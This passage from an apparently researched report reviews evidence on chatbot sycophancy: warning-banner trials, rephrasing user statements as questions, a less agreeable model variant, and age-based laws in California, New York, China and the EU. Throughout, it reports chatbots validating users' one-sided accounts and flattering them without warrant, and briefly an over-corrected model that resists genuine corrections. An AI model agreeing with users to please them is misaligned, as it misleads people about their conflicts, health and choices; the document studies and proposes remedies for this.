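| Likelihood of using it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
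| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both sycophancy warnings made people think less of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give "a false sense of protection".

### How much the trial rules out

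The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter, so they would conclude that a label had no meaningful effect on people's judgments only if the margin of error stayed below 0.15 in the helpful direction. Of the four results for the two sycophancy warnings, only the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair meets this rule. The margins for the other three extend to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20, so those results are inconclusive.

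Combining the results for the two warnings gives slightly clearer estimates. By a rough calculation, seeing either warning lowered people's sense of being in the right by about 0.085, with a margin from −0.18 to 0.01. This could be chance or a real effect of about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. For willingness to repair, the combined estimate is close to zero, and the upper end of the margin is about 0.12. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that such banners don't make people much more willing to apologise, but weaker evidence that they leave people just as sure they are right.

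It provides less evidence about trust, because the warnings barely lowered trust. If we picked at random one person who saw the shorter warning and one who saw no banner, the unwarned person would have more moral trust in the chatbot only about 55% of the time.

We can work out what so small a drop in trust should do. Agreement in the Stanford live chat raised people's sense of being in the right by about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with criticism. Suppose it had the same influence here, and that the shorter warning worked only by lowering moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations:

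| How the AI's influence depends on trust | Expected change in feeling in the right (d) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 |
| As strongly as in the conspiracy dialogues | −0.03 |
| So strongly that it vanishes one standard deviation below average trust | −0.11 |

The trial's estimate was −0.08, and its margin of error includes all three figures. These banners did not make people deeply suspicious, though one that did might have protected them.

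The trial also can't show what share of the harm a warning removes, because every participant talked to a sycophantic AI. That would require another group that talked to a neutral AI. If we again use the Stanford figure of 0.6 for the total influence on people's sense of being in the right, the shorter warning would have removed about 13% of it, and at most about a third. But the Stanford comparison was with a critical AI, so some of that gap may have come from the criticism. If half of it did, the shorter warning would have removed about a quarter of the influence of agreement, and at most nearly two-thirds.

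Agreement alone may have had little effect on people in the banner trial, leaving little for a warning to reduce. In the experiment with 1,099 people described earlier, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who used a neutral one.

The researchers also didn't measure trust before the conversation, so their results don't show whether the banners worked better on trusting people than on wary ones. Wary people may have had nothing to learn from the banners.

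### Other experiments with warnings

Warnings seem no more effective in politics than in personal conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

Yet one kind of disclosure does work against a different kind of influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. Of those who saw the label, 98% recalled it afterwards, but nearly everyone in the unlabelled group had also realised they were talking to an AI.

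A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. People argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

This reduction is much larger than the one in the conspiracy dialogues, where the AI kept most of its effect even when people were told it would try to change their minds. The dialogues differed in several ways, but one likely reason is that people can dismiss a general notice more easily than a quotation from secret instructions.

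A company could hardly copy this disclosure for sycophancy. In the banner trial, an equally specific card would have told people that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to find their behaviour justified. Ordinary chatbots usually have no such instruction, because their sycophancy comes mostly from training. The company can truthfully say only that its chatbot "may" agree when it shouldn't, so users have to judge for themselves whether it is doing so now. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that even their disclosure might lose its effect as people got used to it, and someone who uses a chatbot every day would see a banner hundreds of times a year.

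### Why people might ignore a warning they believe

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings changed people's opinion of the AI more than they changed its influence on them. One is that agreement influences people through how it makes them feel. None of the banners changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. In the three-week trial, feeling understood statistically accounted for more of the shift towards AI advice than finding the conversations helpful did. The researchers also cite earlier work in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. This fits the opening section's idea that people may take agreement as permission rather than evidence, although the banner trial didn't test that directly.

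People may also accept that the bias described in a warning affects others but doubt that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. A woman who reads that chatbots flatter users can agree and still think the chatbot was right when it told her that her sister had been unreasonable.

Finally, a warning might make people feel they now understand how the AI works, and so rely on it more comfortably. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested an assistant that argued against experts' recommendations. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied on the assistant more, but did not trust it more. The study did not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so this result only hints at what a warning would do.

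These explanations imply different remedies. If people think a general warning doesn't apply to them, a notice about their own conversation might work better, such as a count of how often the chatbot has agreed with them. If warnings fail because people feel understood by the chatbot, a better notice would probably fail too.

A user who does heed the banner still can't tell which replies are flattery, a problem the informed users also had in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. A chatbot that sometimes agrees without good reason also agrees with many people who are right, so a user who discounts all agreement will doubt some good decisions. The banner trial could not measure this harm because the AI took every user's side regardless of the facts.

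Warnings might still reduce total harm by making people use chatbots less, even if each conversation did as much damage as before. Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's stated likelihood of returning, but the researchers asked only about intentions, after a single conversation. If the people who take warnings most seriously use AI only twice a month, their staying away would prevent very little harm.

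### Turning statements into questions

Changing the model reduces unwarranted agreement, so this approach doesn't depend on what users believe about AI. In the number puzzle, for example, people did much better with randomly chosen examples than with an ordinary chatbot, even though nobody had warned them.

In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) looked for what prompts a model to be sycophantic and used the answer to design a remedy. The work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rephrased each one in ten ways that were not questions. To take an invented example, "Is it a good idea to text my ex?" could become "It is a good idea to text my ex", "I believe it is a good idea" or "I am convinced it is a good idea". Other versions replaced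 "I believe" with "the user believes" or reversed the claim.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the prompts, and two other language models graded the answers with a detailed rubric. Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Answers to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, according to AISI's summary of the work, *Ask Don't Tell*. Answers were more sycophantic when the prompt sounded more certain, and when it said "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

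People who are sure of themselves would therefore get the most agreement, largely regardless of whether they trust AI. A man who distrusts chatbots but says he was obviously right to shout at his neighbour may get a more flattering reply than a man who trusts them and asks whether he was right.

The remedy is to rephrase the user's statement as a question before answering it. In the one-step version, a single model rephrases the statement and then replies. In the two-step version, one model writes the question and another answers it. Both versions reduced sycophancy much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the two-step version worked best. Perhaps the second model favours the user's opinion less because its input doesn't show how strongly the user holds it.

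Users can do the rephrasing themselves, but that protects only those who remember to do it, and someone angry enough to want support is unlikely to stop and redraft. A company can apply the one-step version to everyone by adding a line to the model's standing instructions.

The remedy could be less effective in practice. The prompts were artificial and the models replied only once, whereas real users can keep objecting until the answer changes. Both graders found the same pattern, but the score depended heavily on which model did the grading, so the 24 points suggest a clear difference but don't measure it precisely. Most importantly, no people took part. The experiment shows that the replies became less sycophantic, but not that anyone would make better decisions after reading them.

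Rephrasing also doesn't address sycophancy that comes from a one-sided account. If someone writes four paragraphs about a selfish husband and ends with "I was right to leave", rephrasing turns the last line into a question, but the four paragraphs still tell only one side of the story. This may limit the benefit in conversations about relationships, where Anthropic found Claude to be sycophantic far more often than average.

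### Correcting too much

Telling a model not to flatter people gives uneven results. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which one instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. In *SWAY* (2026), a direct instruction against sycophancy helped some models, did nothing for others and made some worse.

*SWAY* also tested a more elaborate prompt that had models reason counterfactually before answering, which brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them. But Claude Haiku leaned slightly against the user's view without either prompt, scoring −0.08, where zero is neutral. The simple instruction pushed it to −0.24 and the elaborate prompt to −0.37. A standing instruction that corrects one model can make another disagree too much, so a company would have to test it again for every model it released.

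A contrarian model also does harm. If a user points out that the chatbot has misread a date, it should change its answer, and a model trained to resist pressure might not. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) is, as its title suggests, about this danger. The aim is a model that changes its answer when it gets a new reason, but not when the user merely repeats the old one more forcefully.

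### What users think of a more accurate assistant

Naveed and Fain gave the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini similar instructions to judge claims on their merits, point out flaws even when nobody had asked, and change its position only for a genuine reason. As earlier sections described, this version was more accurate under pressure. It scored about the same as the unmodified version on a standard test of general knowledge, 53% against 54%.

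It also became less sycophantic about personal matters, though not evenly:

| Share of replies or cases | Unmodified | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 78% | 50% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions | 50% | 20% |
| Cleared both sides of the same conflict | 25% | 19% |

For the last row, the researchers gave the model 1,591 conflicts twice, told once from each side, and counted how often it judged that neither narrator was in the wrong. The objective instructions reduced this tendency to side with the narrator by only about a fifth, much less than they reduced the model's acceptance of assumptions. An accuracy-first model may therefore protect people who ask about quarrels less than its score on factual questions suggests.

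Users liked the objective version less than the unmodified one. People who discussed policy with the objective version rated their trust in its information and reasoning about 0.52 points lower on a five-point scale (plausible range 0.25 to 0.78). Their average satisfaction was also lower, at 3.76 compared with 4.41. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so people did not on the whole dislike the objective version.

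So people put less trust in the version that held on to correct answers more often. Their ratings were not necessarily unreasonable, because they were discussing questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics and could not see how the AI performed on questions with known answers. But a company that chose between the two versions by asking users would pick the less accurate one.

People may have disliked the objective version partly for its curtness and not only for its disagreement, since its instructions also told it to be brief and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately. If tone is to blame, a warm assistant that disagrees when it should could keep most of the accuracy without losing as much approval. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar, a chatbot that asks questions to help people think through a situation before it offers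 a view.

Users also gained little in exchange for the lower satisfaction, at least in the tasks the researchers set. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote complaints about the wrong headphones and noisy neighbours, then revised them after feedback from one of the versions. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the unmodified one, but their final emails were no better. An email about headphones leaves little room for frank advice to help. Such advice might be more useful to someone about to put their savings into a friend's restaurant.

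People sometimes notice the benefits of being challenged. Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People whose chatbot validated them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, but those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. A popular chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

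### Would wary users stop using it?

A half-point drop in trust may matter more for people who had little trust to begin with. Someone who already half expects a chatbot to be useless might give up after one brusque reply, while an enthusiast would try again. A company that made its model more accurate could lose the users who would have used it most carefully. But wary people may distrust chatbots because chatbots flatter, in which case they would welcome one that didn't.

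No study has tested this. Naveed and Fain asked people beforehand how often they used AI but not how much they trusted it. They also didn't ask whether people would come back. People with the objective version had slightly longer discussions than people with the unmodified one (3.6 exchanges against 3.4), but the study paid them to take part, so this shows little about what they would do at home.

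The closest evidence comes from the three-week trial, where the neutral AI drew people towards AI advice less than the sycophantic one did. This difference did not detectably vary with prior trust, which gives no sign that wary users would be quicker to leave a less agreeable AI. But the trial could reliably have detected only a very large difference between wary and trusting users, and participants were supposed to keep talking to their AI whether they liked it or not.

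For the total burden, it probably matters more whether heavy users leave. In the invented example from the opening section, a trusting user had 20 advice conversations a month and a wary user had 2, which cost them $20 and $2 in errors. Suppose a company halves the rate of unwarranted agreement from 10% to 5%. If both users stay, their costs fall to $10 and $1. Now suppose that one of them moves to a rival whose chatbot agrees without warrant 20% of the time:

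| Who moves to the more agreeable rival | Trusting user's cost | Wary user's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| The wary user | $10 | $4 | $14 |
| The trusting user | $40 | $1 | $41 |

The total was $22 before the change, so it still falls if the wary user leaves but nearly doubles if the trusting user leaves. If more than a third of heavy users like this one switched, the change would do more harm than good among them. If the wary user stopped using chatbots, flattery would no longer harm them, but they would also lose whatever good advice they had been getting.

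It is just as uncertain whether heavy users would switch, because people preferred the sycophantic AI in the choice study but not in the economic experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. People may accept a model somewhat less agreeable than today's as long as it isn't cold.

To find out, a company could ask new users how much they trust AI, give a random half of them a more accurate model, and count who is still using it three months later. It would also need to ask those who left what they use instead.

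## Protections aimed at particular groups

The measures in the previous section treat every user alike. Several laws and at least one widely used product give some users more protection than others, mostly based on age. None involves measuring how much users trust AI, and most deal mainly with dangers other than sycophancy, such as suicide, sexual content and emotional dependence.

| Measure | Who gets extra protection | Sign used | What it does about sycophancy | Status |
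|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Under-18s | The company knows the user's age | Nothing | In force, but a newer law deletes its rules for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Under-18s | Age data from devices and app stores | Limits "excessive praise or flattery" | Signed September 2026; main duties start 1 July 2027 |
| New York S9051 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age is unchecked | Age check | Bans "flattery or sycophancy" | Signed October 2026; starts 1 January 2027 |
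| China's rules on human-like AI | Minors and older people | Age | Aims mainly at emotional dependence | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | None for individual users | Bans exploiting the vulnerability, if significant harm is likely | Applies since February 2025 |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Accounts that probably belong to under-18s | Behaviour and account details | Aims mainly at sensitive content | In use |

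### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Some of its rules protect everyone, such as the requirement that companies have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is under 18, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content. The law does not mention flattery or agreement.

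California has since replaced the rules for minors with SB 1119. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law's short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

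*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) deletes SB 243's rules for known minors and adds new ones that start on 1 July 2027. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. If the deletion follows that schedule, the old protections will end six months before the new ones begin.

Under the new law, a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. Companies that determine ages must do so mainly from data that operating systems and app stores pass to apps. By default, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or from using "excessive praise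 or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

In the formula for total burden, the time limits reduce the amount of use, and the rule on flattery reduces the rate of unwarranted agreement. The two-hour daily limit is more than four times what the most engaged adult averaged in the four-week ChatGPT trial. It might therefore interrupt the very heavy use seen in the chat logs of people who came to harm, but it would not affect a teenager who spends ten minutes asking about a quarrel.

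### Banning flattery

The California bill originally covered sycophancy more broadly. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analysed a version that barred "excessively sycophantic" responses. That version defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to keep the user engaged, and "excessively" as enough to impair the user's autonomy or choices.

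The final wording, which is about praise and flattery, probably covers less than the earlier wording. Suppose a 15-year-old describes a row with her best friend, and the chatbot replies in a neutral tone that the friend broke her trust and that it makes sense to stop speaking to the friend. The earlier wording might have covered this reply, but the final wording probably doesn't, because the reply validates her without praising her. In the experiments on economic decisions, the number puzzle and political opinions, one-sided arguments and evidence seemed to matter more than compliments. The law may therefore remove the sycophancy that users notice most easily but not the kind that affects them most.

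The committee's analysis also cited the Stanford experiments and warned that sycophancy is harmful, "and not just for vulnerable populations". But the law requires protection from flattery only for children.

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), goes further. It bars companies from offering minors twelve features, one of which is producing answers that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It applies to nearly any chatbot that can hold a conversation, with exceptions for customer service, workplace systems and tools that can discuss only one subject. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

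As first introduced, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) banned only answers that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. The final law drops the safety condition and defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 13-year-old solves an equation and the chatbot replies "Great work!", most parents would call that encouragement, but a company worried about breaking the law might remove it.

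Agreement is even harder to police. If a teenager complains that a teacher marked her unfairly, the chatbot has only her account, so neither the company nor a court may be able to tell whether agreeing with her was sycophantic. The state's attorney general can write more detailed rules, which could require the chatbot to mention what it doesn't know or how the teacher might see things. A court could check the transcript to see whether the chatbot did so.

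Under New York's age check, a company may offer the banned features only to users it has verified as adults. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. An adult who declines the check should therefore get the same unflattering chatbot as a child, which makes the law partly a uniform measure.

### China, the European Union and ChatGPT

China has rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction, such as companions and virtual partners. The rules include measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and older people, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The authorities' concerns include emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like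 interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that services may not give minors content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits.

These rules might reduce flattery in companion apps, because flattery can feed emotional dependence. But they don't apply to services without continuing emotional interaction, so they may not protect a pensioner who asks an ordinary chatbot to approve a bad investment.

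Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that persuades a lonely 80-year-old man to stop taking his heart medicine might meet this test, but one that leaves him slightly more sure he was right about his daughter almost certainly would not. The Act doesn't require companies to sort their users, and high trust in AI does not count as a vulnerability on its own.

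OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that looks for signs that a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The signs include how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they gave, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT automatically switches to its version for teenagers.

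The safeguards listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* include blocks on graphic violence, sexual roleplay, depictions of self-harm and content about extreme beauty standards. These restrict which topics ChatGPT will discuss, so it could apply all of them and still side with the 15-year-old against her best friend.

### The case for tailoring agreement

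All these measures assume that some people need less flattery, or less contact with chatbots, than others. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), are also considering whether some people would benefit from more flattery. As LaMontagne describes their project, a nervous new employee might need encouragement to use good advice, while an experienced manager might trust an AI more if it gave none. Raux compares this to choosing different people as friends.

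In the project's first stage, the researchers measure how sycophantic leading models are. In the second, they have people use AI tools with different levels of sycophancy and record how far their opinions shift. In the third, they examine whether people's decisions get better or worse. They vary numerical sycophancy (moving the answer towards the user's belief) separately from verbal sycophancy (flattery and reassurance). They also ask participants how confident they were at the start and how much sycophancy they recognise.

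The last question could help test Conlon and Schwardmann's theory that flattery misleads people only when they underestimate it. Starting confidence is also useful to measure, because Jones and colleagues found that unsure people were poor at telling a chatbot's good arguments from its bad ones. But neither measure is the same as trust in AI. LaMontagne describes the experiment as under way and reports no results, so the project gives a reason to study tailoring but doesn't yet show that it works.

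The case for it is much stronger for verbal sycophancy than for numerical sycophancy. Suppose the new employee thinks a project will take 80 days, and the chatbot's honest estimate is 100. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.3, roughly what people give advice in experiments, she moves to 86. A numerically sycophantic chatbot tells her 90 to please her. She would need to give that advice a weight of more than 0.6 to end up above 86. Halving the distance between the advice and her belief therefore helps only if it more than doubles the weight she gives the advice.

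Praise doesn't have this drawback. The chatbot could compliment her careful planning and still tell her 100 days. However, the experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggested that warmth may make people more willing to accept whatever follows, including mistakes.

Clear evidence that sycophancy affects some people more than others would not be enough to justify tailoring chatbots to different groups. Suppose we score how much a chatbot improves users' decisions. Users who are unsure of themselves gain 4 points from a plain chatbot and 1 from a flattering one, while confident users gain 3 and 2. Flattery reduces the gain three times as much for unsure users, so confidence moderates its effect, but both groups do better with the plain chatbot.

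Tailoring helps only if different groups do best with different chatbots. If unsure users gained 4 points from the flattering chatbot and 2 from the plain one, while confident users gained 1 and 3, giving each group its better match would produce an average gain of 3.5. Giving everyone the same chatbot would produce 2.5, whichever it was. The average gain from tailoring would fall to 3.0 if the company matched a quarter of each group wrongly, and to 2.5 if it guessed at random. The MIT researchers will need to show both that the best chatbot differs between groups and that a company can tell which group a user belongs to.

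### Putting people in the wrong group

Even an accurate system wrongly flags many people when it looks for a small group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and a system recognises 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults. It flags 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. A 40-year-old man who is retaking school exams and studies in the late afternoon, for example, might look much like a teenager. The system misses the other 10 minors, so they get no extra protection.

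How much these mistakes matter depends on what happens to people placed in the wrong group. The man may be no worse off, or even better off, with a chatbot that flatters him less, but he has a real grievance if he gets a two-hour limit the night before his exam. Companies can therefore apply mild protections widely, but they need to be more certain that a user belongs in the group before imposing strict ones.

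Adults whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as minors can correct the mistake by verifying their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. Some people will not want to give proof of identity to another company, particularly if they use the chatbot to discuss an illness or an affair. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, objected to an earlier version of New York's bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, raising concerns about privacy and security. The final law requires companies to delete information they collect for an age check and to offer at least one method that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous.

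Protections are also easier to target by age than by trust in AI, because a document can prove a person's age but not how much they trust AI.

### Guessing who trusts the chatbot

A company could try to estimate trust from a user's conversations. It might have a language model read them and score how readily the person accepts answers, how often they argue and how much they confide.

The trust scores would probably be inaccurate. The sceptical father who asked about his child's rash would look very trusting, because he did what the chatbot told him. Someone who argues with every answer would look sceptical, so the company might relax its safeguards for them. Yet Anthropic's figures suggest that people who push back get more flattery. Jones and colleagues also substantially changed people's trust within a few rounds of questions, so a score from last month could be out of date.

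Accurate scores would create a different problem, because a list of people who believe whatever a chatbot tells them would be at least as useful for selling them things as for protecting them. Advertisers would pay for it and fraudsters would try to steal it. To make the list, the company would also have to examine the conversations in which people said the most about their marriages, health and fears. Most users who were promised less flattery would presumably not expect the company to do this.

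The new state laws make this kind of profiling harder for minors. New York bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's personal matters from any earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. This stops a companion app from bringing up last week's break-up to keep a teenager talking, but it might also stop the app from detecting that she has grown more dependent over a month. California's default limit on memory exempts information that a company needs to keep a child safe, while New York's rule has no such exemption.

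Asking people would be less intrusive. A company could ask new users whether they want the chatbot to challenge them, and delete the answer if they change their minds. But the people most at risk may not recognise that they need to be challenged, and as the next problem shows, people do not always ask for what is good for them.

### Giving validation to those who ask for it

LaMontagne reports that some AI companies now let users choose their chatbot's personality. This respects people's preferences and requires no profiling. It also lets the people who most want reassurance choose the most reassuring chatbot. In the choice study described earlier, more than half of participants preferred the sycophantic AI.

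A system that learns from each user's reactions could produce the same result without a menu. Suppose a woman asks every night whether her husband is to blame for their problems. She gives a thumbs-up to each reply that blames him and closes the app when a reply doesn't. Because the system is built to increase her satisfaction, it learns to blame the husband, and by that measure the tailoring has succeeded.

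Tailoring responses to users' confidence carries the same danger, because a system that offers unsure people more reassurance would be reassuring those least able to spot its mistakes.

Companies could avoid much of this by letting users choose the tone of an answer but not its content. A user could ask for a gentle or blunt answer, and the AI would still tell her that her story leaves out her husband's side. Warmth would still affect how readily people accept mistakes, but users could no longer choose mistaken content.

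### Treating older people as fragile

China's rules single out older people, and the evidence gives some reason for concern. In the Japanese experiment with moral dilemmas, an AI's arguments may have swayed older adults somewhat more than younger ones. But the older adults still kept most of their judgments (60%).

Extra protection can easily become condescending. For example, a retired pharmacist of 78 might ask a chatbot whether two drugs interact. Because the chatbot has her age, it might leave out the technical details, tell her twice that AI makes mistakes and suggest that she ask a relative for help. She knows far more about drugs than most 30-year-olds, who would have got a full answer. She would then either keep using chatbots and get worse answers than other people, or give up on them and lose useful information.

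The danger in such a conversation comes mainly from the subject, because a wrong answer about medicines can hurt anyone. When a question concerns drugs, a company could have its chatbot check doses carefully and ask what other medicines the person takes. Older people would probably benefit most, but the company would not have to treat anyone differently because of age. Some older people may need more help because their thinking has declined, as Tamura and colleagues' results suggest. They or their families could turn on further protections that are available to everyone.

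### When targeting removes more harm

Apart from these objections, a targeted measure can remove no more harm than the targeted group suffers. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Of 100 users, 20 belong to a group with a susceptibility of 0.3, and the other 80 have a susceptibility of 0.2. Everyone uses the chatbot equally, meets the same rate of unwarranted agreement and loses the same amount from each error. The burdens are then proportional to

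targeted group: 20 × 0.3 = 6
everyone else: 80 × 0.2 = 16

The group's members are 1.5 times as susceptible as other people, and they bear 6/22 of the harm, or 27%. If a company found every member and protected them completely, it would remove that 27%. A less sycophantic model that cut everyone's harm by 40% would remove more, so targeting the group is not the better choice, even though its members are more susceptible.

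If the group also uses the chatbot ten times as much, its burden rises from 6 to 60, or 79% of the new total of 76. A targeted measure that prevented 70% of the harm to the group would remove 55% of all harm.

| | Share of harm in the group | Removed by perfect targeting | Removed by targeting that prevents 70% of the group's harm | Removed by a uniform cut of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use | 27% | 27% | 19% | 40% |
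| Group uses it ten times as much | 79% | 79% | 55% | 40% |

With the same susceptibilities, perfect targeting prevents more harm than the uniform cut once the group uses the chatbot about 1.8 times as much as other people. If targeting prevents 70% of the group's harm, the group has to use the chatbot about 3.6 times as much as other people before targeting does better than the uniform cut.

Preventing 70% of the group's harm is also optimistic, because a company has to find the group's members and then give them a protection that works. If it finds 70% of them and halves their harm, it prevents only 35% of the group's harm. That is less than the uniform measure prevents, even if the group suffers all of the harm. The banners in the previous section had little effect on people's judgments, so showing them to exactly the right users would not achieve much.

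These figures suggest that companies that want to target protections should look at amount of use before trust or age. In the example, the difference in use matters far more than the difference in susceptibility, and a company already has records of use. Age is a weaker sign, because no two adult age groups in Pew's figures differ tenfold in overall chatbot use. Heavy use alone is not enough either, because much of it may be for work. A company would have to sort conversations by topic and count those about personal matters, which is somewhat intrusive, but less so than scoring how gullible each person seems.

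The severity of each error has the same effect in the formula as use. If the group used the chatbot no more than others but each error harmed its members ten times as much, it would again bear 79% of the harm. This may be the best argument for special rules for teenagers. No experiment has shown that flattery sways them more than adults, but a mistake at 14 can affect someone's schooling or health for decades, and societies already protect children from risks that adults may choose to take. Lawmakers who relied on this argument would not need to wait for proof that teenagers are more susceptible. But the argument depends on the errors being serious, so it justifies rules about suicide and self-harm better than rules about praise for homework.

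A uniform measure can also leave harm unfairly distributed. After a 40% cut, members of the susceptible group would still suffer 50% more harm per conversation than everyone else. Someone who thinks the worst-off deserve priority might accept a smaller total reduction in harm to help them. The uniform cut would also fall short of 40% if many heavy users moved to a more agreeable rival. A targeted measure could lose users this way too, perhaps more so if the people it covers can see that others get a friendlier version.

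### A floor for everyone and additions for some

Companies and lawmakers can combine uniform and targeted measures. Suppose a uniform measure removes 40% of everyone's harm, and a targeted one then prevents 70% of what remains in the targeted group. Together they remove about 51% of the harm if everyone uses the chatbot equally, and 73% if people in the group use it ten times as much as others. The uniform measure protects people even if the wrong group was targeted, and the targeted one helps if the harm is concentrated in that group.

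SB 243 had this structure for suicide, with a crisis procedure for every user and further rules for known minors. A similar floor for sycophancy would require that a chatbot's factual answers not depend on what the user hopes to hear, or on the user's age or estimated trust. When a user described a quarrel, the chatbot would point out that it had heard only one side. Users could still choose a warm or a blunt tone. Because this floor changes the model, it would protect people who distrust AI but accept its approval, as well as trusting people whom no system has identified as such.

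The more an extra protection restricts a group, the stronger its justification would need to be. Time limits and having memory off by default seem reasonable for children, because the harm could be severe and parents can adjust the settings. For adults who discuss personal problems with a chatbot for hours every day, a company might suggest a break or offer a summary of how often the chatbot has agreed with them, and let them decline. Age alone seems a poor reason to restrict older people, at least until a larger experiment shows that flattery affects them more and that a particular protection helps. If such an experiment found no difference, the company could drop the extra protection for older people without weakening the protections everyone has.

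Someone has to collect and publish the evidence for these decisions. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required companies to assess how risks differ between age groups, and would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. Under the final law, companies must still assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, but the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. An auditor could therefore find that the limits on flattery made no difference to teenagers, or that adults needed them just as much, without the legislature or the public finding out.
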